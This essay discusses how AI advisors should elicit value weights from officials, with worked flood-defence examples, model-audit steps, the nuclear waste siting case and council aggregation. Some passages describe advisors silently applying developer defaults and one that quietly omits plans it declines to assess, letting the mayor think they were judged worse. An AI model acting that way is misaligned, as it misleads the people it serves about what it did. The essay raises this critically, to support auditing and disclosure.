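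Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, studied the use of language models to supply value weights in healthcare, where asking patients, doctors and managers for theirs is slow and hard to repeat. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each copy scored the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime.

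In all 12 comparisons, each copy initially gave the criterion linked to its role more weight than the others did. After the copies saw each other's scores and revised their own over three rounds, the difference clearly survived in three comparisons and reversed in six. When they exchanged arguments as well as scores, it survived in only one. Simply moving the copies' scores towards the average preserved all 12 differences, so the discussion itself lost information.

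In a second experiment, larger models from the same family chose between emergency department plans that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor-injuries unit. Qwen3.5-9B chose whichever plan came first 85.5 to 90.3 per cent of the time, depending on the role it was playing. In 6 of 30 checks, it picked a plan worse on both criteria. Qwen3.5-27B passed all 30 checks, but reversing the order still changed its choice for 39 to 71 per cent of the pairs of plans.

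Fitting weights to such choices can produce a number that looks meaningful. When the smaller model played a patient, its estimated weight on waiting time was 0.70, but the uncertainty range covered every possible weight, from 0 to 1. Boresta and colleagues conclude that anyone using such weights should audit them first.

Better models would probably give steadier weights, but using those weights would still defeat the purpose of asking. The advisor asks for weights because the decision belongs to the mayor, and choosing the weights is her part of it. Even a model that perfectly predicted what most mayors would say would not have asked this one. Its table and scores would look the same as those based on an interview, so a resident could easily mistake the model's weights for the mayor's.

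A developer could still use model-supplied weights before the interview to find out which trade-offs affect the advice. The advisor should not show these weights to the mayor until she has given her own, because she might anchor on them.

### What developers' published rules cover

Companies that train AI models publish rules for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presented an earlier version, describes a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines. The models should help people make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda.

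*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the early 2025 version by level. Taking an objective point of view is a user-level default. Under another user-level rule, the model presents views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, so the mayor could ask for the strongest case for the pumps. Under a developer-level rule, the model provides information without giving regulated advice, which could affect a flood advisor's answer if she asked about the city's legal liability.

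According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers can adjust the style of OpenAI's models and give them specialised roles, but they can't have a model pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI may cut off developers who break its policies. The Spec also bars models from steering users by stressing some viewpoints and omitting others.

A pump manufacturer that hid a default value of $200,000 in a flood advisor would break the rule against secret agendas. A developer whose model happened to fill in the same value probably wouldn't, since nobody had an agenda, but the mayor would get the same advice. The model could even present the pros and cons of each plan evenly and still base its recommendation on the default.

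Chiu and colleagues drew their 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, from the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. But a list of values doesn't determine how a model trades them off. The leading models in that study all ranked privacy first or second, while their rankings of care differed widely.

A constitution can also specify which value takes priority in a conflict, as the rules Che and Wu wrote for their experiments did. Such a ranking doesn't set how much of one value to give up for another. Applied literally, "safety before cost" would justify spending $5bn to spare one more home.

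### Limits that a developer can defend openly

Some built-in values belong in an advisor. A developer could reasonably refuse to help a mayor hide flood forecasts from residents, although she never agreed to that limit. The refusal is defensible if the developer publishes the rule in advance, gives reasons that apply to every client, and has the advisor say when it is applying the rule. The mayor can then object or take that part of the work elsewhere, whereas she can't object to a $200,000 default she doesn't know about.

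If the advisor tells the mayor that it does not assess plans involving forced moves and has therefore left out the wall and Retreat, she can ask her engineers to assess them. If it just recommends the pumps, she may think it assessed the other plans and found them worse. Even if the advisor discloses this limit, a city planning flood defences should probably choose a different advisor, because cities sometimes have lawful reasons to move people.

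Defaults are harder to avoid than refusals because no interview can cover every trade-off. A developer can make a default open by labelling it, letting the mayor change it, and telling her the value at which the advice would change.

### An audit that changes only the model

Someone outside the developer's company could look for hidden values by keeping the mayor's weights and the engineers' facts fixed and changing the model:

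1. Give every model the same facts, criteria, trade-off rates, commitments and decision rule, in the same words.
2. Calculate the correct scores with ordinary software.
3. Run each model many times, with the plans in different orders and the request in several phrasings, to see how much its advice varies. Check that it does more than pick the first option, as Boresta and colleagues did.
4. Compare the models' advice with the calculated answer and with each other. Count a difference between models only if it is larger than the variation within each one.
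5. Change one fact in small steps and record when each model's advice switches.

The last step can reveal the rate a model is using. Suppose the only options are the wall and the pumps, and the auditor gradually raises the cost of the wall. By the mayor's rates, sparing 1,800 homes is worth about $667m and moving 100 households costs $33m, so the wall is worth $633m more than the pumps. Since the pumps cost $100m, a model that follows her rates should switch to the pumps when the wall's cost passes about $733m. A model that prices a home at $200,000 would switch at about $427m.

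The experiment by Cedro and colleagues covers half of such an audit. They made the same offers to six models and measured where each one switched, but the user never named a price. Adding a line such as "I want at least €8 for an hour's wait" would test whether the models' prices converge on €8. If they did, the differences between models would come from defaults that an advisor can replace by asking the user; if not, the models would be overriding the user's stated values.

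The audit can't detect a value that all the models share, such as the preference for growth over connection that Chen and colleagues found in all three models they tested, each from a different company. It also gives every model the same facts and criteria, so it misses anything left out of them. The auditor should run a second version that gives each model only a description of the city's problem, then compare the criteria and plans the models suggest with each other and, ideally, with lists from local engineers and residents. The auditor should repeat both versions whenever the developer updates the model.

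### What disclosure achieves

A developer might reply that human advisors have values too, and they do, as the discount rates of Nordhaus and Stern showed. Law students who worked with Han and colleagues received the same legal questions, but different groups named transparency, professional neutrality or conflict of interest as the deciding consideration. It would be unreasonable to demand an advisor without built-in values, because none can exist.

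The reply doesn't justify hiding the developer's values. A mayor who distrusts a consultant can hire another with different views, but several flood advisors may run on the same model. Software is also easier to test, because an auditor can give a model the same plan forty times with one number changed, while a human engineer would soon notice the repetition.

The usual remedy is disclosure, which is more useful when it is specific. A notice that the advisor "may reflect its developer's values" would give the mayor nothing to correct, so the advisor would still recommend the pumps. If the advisor disclosed that it had assumed $200,000 for each home spared and would recommend the wall above about $241,000, she would enter $370,000 and get the wall. The $241,000 threshold is slightly higher than the earlier $237,000 because it holds fixed her price for moving a household, about $333,000, rather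 than her relocation weight.

Even a specific disclosure can influence the mayor if it comes too early, because the $200,000 could act as an anchor. If its effect were as strong as the wheel of fortune's, a mayor whose own price was $255,000 would say about $235,000 and get the pumps. The advisor should therefore ask for her price before showing its default.

A long list of defaults would be little better than a vague notice, particularly since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues accepted flawed advice more readily after answering questions. The advisor could show only the defaults that would change the recommendation if they varied within a plausible range, such as the price of a flooded home in the flood plan. Somebody still has to decide what range is plausible, and the list should include that person's name.

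Developers can disclose only the values they know about. They may not have noticed that the advisor ignores shallow floods or never looks for plans above a certain cost, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. An outside audit might find these gaps if the auditor also compares the advisor's data and list of plans with the engineers' own.

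## Use by public officials and groups

Replacing the developer's default of $200,000 per flooded home with the mayor's own figure of $370,000 makes the advice follow her values, but it doesn't establish that hers are the right values to use. A patient who tells an advisor how much she minds side effects will suffer them herself, whereas the mayor's figure affects the families who stay dry, the families who have to move and the taxpayers who pay, hardly any of whom will have spoken to the advisor.

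### Whose weights an official should use

Voters elected the mayor partly for her judgment, which is a reason to let her use her own weights. But she may think she should follow the residents' priorities when they differ from hers, and legislators may already have ranked some of the criteria. The choice of weights can change the plan. If the mayor would pay $370,000 to spare a home and the typical resident would pay $150,000, the advisor recommends the wall if it uses her figure and the pumps if it uses theirs. Before asking for a number, the advisor should therefore ask whether she is answering for herself or for the city, and record her answer.

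Asking residents directly for their weights is difficult. *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making (2020)* reports a survey about wastewater systems in which 298 people in the Paris region gave swing weights online. Only 12 per cent followed the procedure. Their weights differed significantly from everyone else's, and most participants said they were unsure of their answers. The survey strengthened existing opinions more often than it changed them. An AI interviewer might help more people follow the procedure than an online form does, but it could also steer the answers of thousands of residents in the same direction.

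The mayor may also hesitate to publish her weights, because they put a price of about $333,000 on a forced move and some voters may be outraged to see any price on one. The US Department of Energy (1986) published a starker figure in an analysis of possible sites for nuclear waste, which treated $200m in costs as equal to 50 expected deaths among the public, or $4m a death. If the mayor keeps her weights private, residents will see only that the wall scored 0.675 and the pumps 0.500, and they may mistake these scores for engineering results.

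### Values laundering

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American government agencies should use AI differently depending on the decision. Officials who decide disability claims apply fairly fixed criteria to many cases, and AI could do much of this work. An air-quality standard requires a long scientific record, which AI could make easier to read and check. But choosing how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions depends on values, and Caputo thinks no technical system can give such a choice democratic legitimacy. He uses the term "values laundering" for cases where an AI system appears to settle the trade-off and its apparent neutrality hides the fact that somebody chose the values.

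For these choices, he wants AI to clarify what is being decided and who would gain or lose, and to leave the decision to people. Members of Congress, for example, could learn that an agency's conclusion depends on the value it placed on a human life and the discount rate it used, and see how the conclusion changes under other assumptions. For the flood plan, the AI would similarly show that the wall is the better choice only if sparing a home is worth more than about $237,000.

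An advisor that asks first also recommends a plan. It hides no value choices from the mayor, since she set the weights, but she could still hide those choices from residents by telling a public meeting that the software picked the wall. Caputo distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it, and an advisor could make the reasons clearer while giving the mayor something else to blame. The city can prevent this by publishing her weights under her name, next to the resulting plan.

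Caputo accepts that better tools won't make politicians want this. Legislators may prefer to blame agencies for unpopular outcomes, and he notes that scientific advice to governments has also faced the charge of values laundering. He warns that an agency could use its AI tool as propaganda without lying, by stressing the benefits of its favoured option and playing down the drawbacks. He would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, and have an independent body check samples of the tool's output. He would also put the tool's design choices on the public record, so that people affected by a decision could challenge them. He does not present these legal proposals as tested remedies.

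### Choosing a site for nuclear waste

One of the best-documented cases of officials giving weights predates AI advisors by decades. A 1982 law required the US Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites for an underground nuclear waste store and recommend three of them to the President for detailed study. In December 1984 the department published a preliminary ranking based on simple scoring methods. After receiving many comments on those methods, it carried out a formal analysis.

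Panels of specialists estimated the effects of a repository at each site, from deaths in transport accidents to damage to archaeological remains. Four senior managers then answered detailed questions about trade-offs. Neither group saw the other's answers, so neither could easily adjust its own to favour a particular site.

The analysts ranked Yucca Mountain in Nevada first, followed by Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Hanford in Washington State. They varied the weights on effects before the repository closed and on effects over the following 100,000 years. The order stayed the same unless nearly all the weight went to the later period, and Hanford was last at every weighting. To help readers judge the extreme weights, the analysts converted them into deaths. Putting more than 0.99 of the weight on the later period would mean accepting over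 350 cancer deaths before closure to avoid one afterwards.

Cost largely determined the ranking, because the sites differed by up to $4.38bn while all five were expected to contain the waste extremely well. The Department of Energy explained that earlier screening had removed sites that did badly on safety or the environment, but that cost had not been a criterion.

In the Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986), published the same month, the Secretary chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. These were the same three sites as in the preliminary ranking of 1984, according to *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), an article in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, so the managers' weights had not changed the decision.

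The Secretary had reasons for setting the costs aside. The official siting guidelines put cost among the least important considerations before closure, the estimates were preliminary, and he was choosing sites to study, not a site to build on. But whether Hanford made the top three depended on exactly what he left out:

| What the analysis counts | Top three sites |
|---|---|
| Everything | Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith |
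| Everything except costs, with a weight below about 0.57 on the period after closure | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Hanford |
| Everything except costs, with a weight above about 0.57 on the period after closure | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton Dome |
| Health and safety only | Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon |

The same guidelines that played down cost also gave "primary significance" to the period after closure. A critic could reasonably take this to mean a weight above 0.57 for that period, which would replace Hanford with Richton Dome.

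The Secretary could have defended Hanford without changing any weights. The law called for him to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable. Yucca Mountain was the only site in tuff (compacted volcanic ash), Hanford was the only one in basalt, and the other three were in salt. Recommending three kinds of rock therefore meant including both Yucca Mountain and Hanford, whatever they cost. The weights would then have mattered only for choosing among the salt sites, where the full analysis put Richton Dome slightly ahead of Deaf Smith. The Secretary did consider the variety of rocks, but only after setting the costs aside and choosing his three sites.

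Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987), in *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, thought the weighting study was well done, although they disagreed with some of its trade-offs and questioned two of its scales. They found the logic of the Secretary's recommendation "weak and unconvincing". Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, estimated that a different set of three sites would have been better by the equivalent of $100m to $400m, and that studying the sites one after another instead of all at once would have saved the equivalent of $1.7bn to $2.0bn. In December 1987 Congress changed the law and named Yucca Mountain as the site to study.

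The study is therefore poor evidence that asking officials for weights improves their decisions. It did make the decision easier to criticise, because anyone who read the two reports could see how much the sites differed and that the ranking had changed when the Secretary dropped the costs. An advisor that kept a similar record would make it easier for the mayor's opponents to criticise the mayor's decision.

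### A British committee and patients' choices

In 2003 the British government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to recommend what to do with the country's long-lived waste. Specialists scored a short list of options and committee members set the weights. The members also judged the options as a whole, without relying on the weighted scores. In 2006 the committee recommended burying the waste deep underground, with secure storage in the meantime. Both methods favoured burial, so the weights probably didn't change the recommendation. They may have made it easier to defend, but so may the committee's wide public consultation, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

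The evidence from medicine is much stronger, although patients decide for themselves rather than for a city. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. The 2024 update of the Cochrane review of these aids pooled more than 200 randomised trials. Compared with patients who received usual care, those who used an aid knew more about their options, felt clearer about their values and were more likely to choose an option that matched those values.

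This suggests that the decisions were better, but it doesn't show that the questions about values improved them, because the aids also gave patients information. A match between values and choice is also an imperfect measure of quality if people form their values while using the aid. For example, an aid that nudged patients towards valuing convenience, and then towards the convenient treatment, would score well.

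### Weights fitted to a favoured plan

Officials often have a favourite option before the analysis starts. Suppose the mayor has told a newspaper that she wants the wall. She gives the advisor weights of 0.4 for flooding, 0.4 for cost and 0.2 for relocation, and it recommends the pumps. She changes the first two to 0.42 and 0.38, which is just enough to put the wall first. Residents who saw only the final weights could not tell that she had picked them to get the wall.

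The advisor can make this harder by recording her weights before she sees any scores. Swing weighting allows this because she needs to know the range of each criterion but not each plan's figures. The advisor then saves her weights with the date and shows her the table.

This safeguard is incomplete because, with only three plans, she can easily guess that the most expensive one is the wall. The four managers at the Department of Energy were probably in a similar position, since the preliminary ranking had been public for more than a year. The disputed change in their case also came after the weights were fixed, when the Secretary removed a criterion. The advisor should therefore save the list of criteria, the commitments and the decision rule along with the weights.

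Software also makes it easier to adjust the weights until they produce a preferred result. A mayor who had to pay analysts for each new calculation might try three sets of weights, but with an AI advisor she could try a hundred in an afternoon and publish the one she liked. The saved record should include every calculation, because the final one alone would not show that she had tried others.

She must still be free to change her mind, since seeing what a set of weights leads to is a good reason to reconsider it. A reviewer can look for signs that she has done more than reconsider:

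- The change is only just large enough to put her favourite first.
- She gives no reason for it, or gives one that would apply equally to a plan she dislikes.
- She doesn't use the new price anywhere else.

The last sign is the easiest to check. If the mayor says that sparing a home each decade is worth $250,000, she should also want to pay for new drains that would spare homes in another district for $150,000 each. If she turns the drains down, the reviewer can ask whether she chose the price to justify the wall or has a reason that isn't on her list of criteria.

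### Two council members

The decision may also belong to a council whose members disagree. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney points out that environmental problems usually involve several people or groups with very different preferences, who mostly weigh the pros and cons informally. He would represent a party's preferences with a utility function, a formula that turns outcomes into a score.

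Suppose council member Reyes gives flooding a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and relocation 0.2, and council member Holt gives flooding 0.3, cost 0.5 and relocation 0.2.

| Plan | Reyes | Holt | Average weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| Retreat | 0.594 | 0.517 | 0.556 |
| Pumps | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.600 |

Reyes ranks the wall first and the pumps last, and Holt ranks them the other way round. Averaging their weights, as the heart-transplant study did with its 26 participants, puts the pumps first, because Holt prefers them to the wall by 0.225 while Reyes prefers the wall by only 0.175. But each margin is on that person's own scale, and there is no evidence that a tenth of a point means the same to both of them.

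The result also depends on what the advisor averages. Reyes's weights imply a price of about $370,000 per flooded home, and Holt's imply about $133,000. Averaging these prices gives about $252,000, which is above the break-even rate, so the advisor recommends the wall. Averaging the weights gives a price of about $222,000, and the advisor recommends the pumps. Both methods treat the two members equally, and someone who knew their views could pick the method that gave the plan he wanted.

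Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Reyes claimed a flooding weight of 0.53 and a cost weight of 0.27, the averages would be 0.415 and 0.385, and the wall would win 0.590 to 0.585. Holt could exaggerate in response, and then neither member's stated weights would be sincere. Recording the weights before the members see the scores would also help here, although both would probably know which way to exaggerate.

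#### Bargaining

A bargaining rule selects a plan that both members prefer to having no agreement. The best-known one, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two members' gains over having no agreement and selects the plan with the largest product. Suppose each member expects the other to win if talks fail. Reyes then expects 0.500 from the pumps and Holt expects 0.475 from the wall. Only Retreat is better for both, with gains of 0.094 and 0.042, so the rule selects it.

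If the advisor instead assumes that failed talks would leave both members with a score of zero, the products are 0.321 for the wall, 0.307 for Retreat and 0.350 for the pumps, and the rule picks the pumps. The outcome depends on an assumption about failure that a developer could easily make without telling anyone. In both versions, the 800 households that Retreat would move count only through the weight that Reyes and Holt give them.

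Actual bargaining can do better than the formula because people can change the plans. An engineer might propose a smaller set of pumps and raising the most exposed houses. Under this plan, 800 homes would flood each decade, the cost would be $250m, and nobody would have to move. It scores 0.721 for Reyes and 0.713 for Holt, so both prefer it to their first choice among the original three. An advisor that only averaged their weights would have reported that the pumps scored highest, and nobody would have had a reason to look for another plan.

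#### Showing each ranking

The advisor can also show the council both rankings instead of combining the members' weights. It can add that the members agree on relocation but disagree about how much money a dry home is worth, and that the choice between the wall and the pumps depends on whether that figure is above or below about $237,000. The council can then debate and vote on whether a dry home is worth more than that. With a larger council, a majority could settle the question even if no two members had the same weights, and each member would be answerable for a vote that residents could understand.

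This is also the best way to handle commitments. If a third member refuses to move any household, her refusal can't be averaged with other people's weights. Treating it as a veto for the whole council would eliminate the wall and Retreat and let one person choose the pumps. The advisor should show that the pumps are the only plan she can accept, and the council should decide how much that matters under its ordinary voting rules.

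The drawback is that the council may remain split, which would leave the city with its current defences. An average always produces an answer, but a council that adopts one has left the hardest part of its decision to whoever designed the formula, which is close to what Caputo means by values laundering.

### An AI that joins the discussion

An AI system could also help the council talk. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 groups of three people who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued the other side when people seemed to be agreeing too early. The model did not know which candidate was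 best.

With the model, 56.5 per cent of the groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. The rate was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more of the private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 items compared with 1.7 in groups without the model.

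A council could benefit in the same way if one member knew that the pumps had failed in a neighbouring town and had not mentioned it. But the hiring task had a right answer, whereas Reyes and Holt could share every fact they had and still disagree about what a dry home is worth. Groups with the model also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement, which helped when participants earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate. In a council, a facilitator that encouraged agreement might lead Holt to stop objecting without changing his mind, and residents who share his view would lose their spokesman.

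American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory for 2025, which Caputo cites, and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The count doesn't show whether any of these systems asks officials for their values before advising them. Caputo's article proposes a design, and Córdova and colleagues studied online participants making a hypothetical hiring decision. It is unclear whether any government has run a trial in which working officials gave an AI advisor their weights for a real decision.
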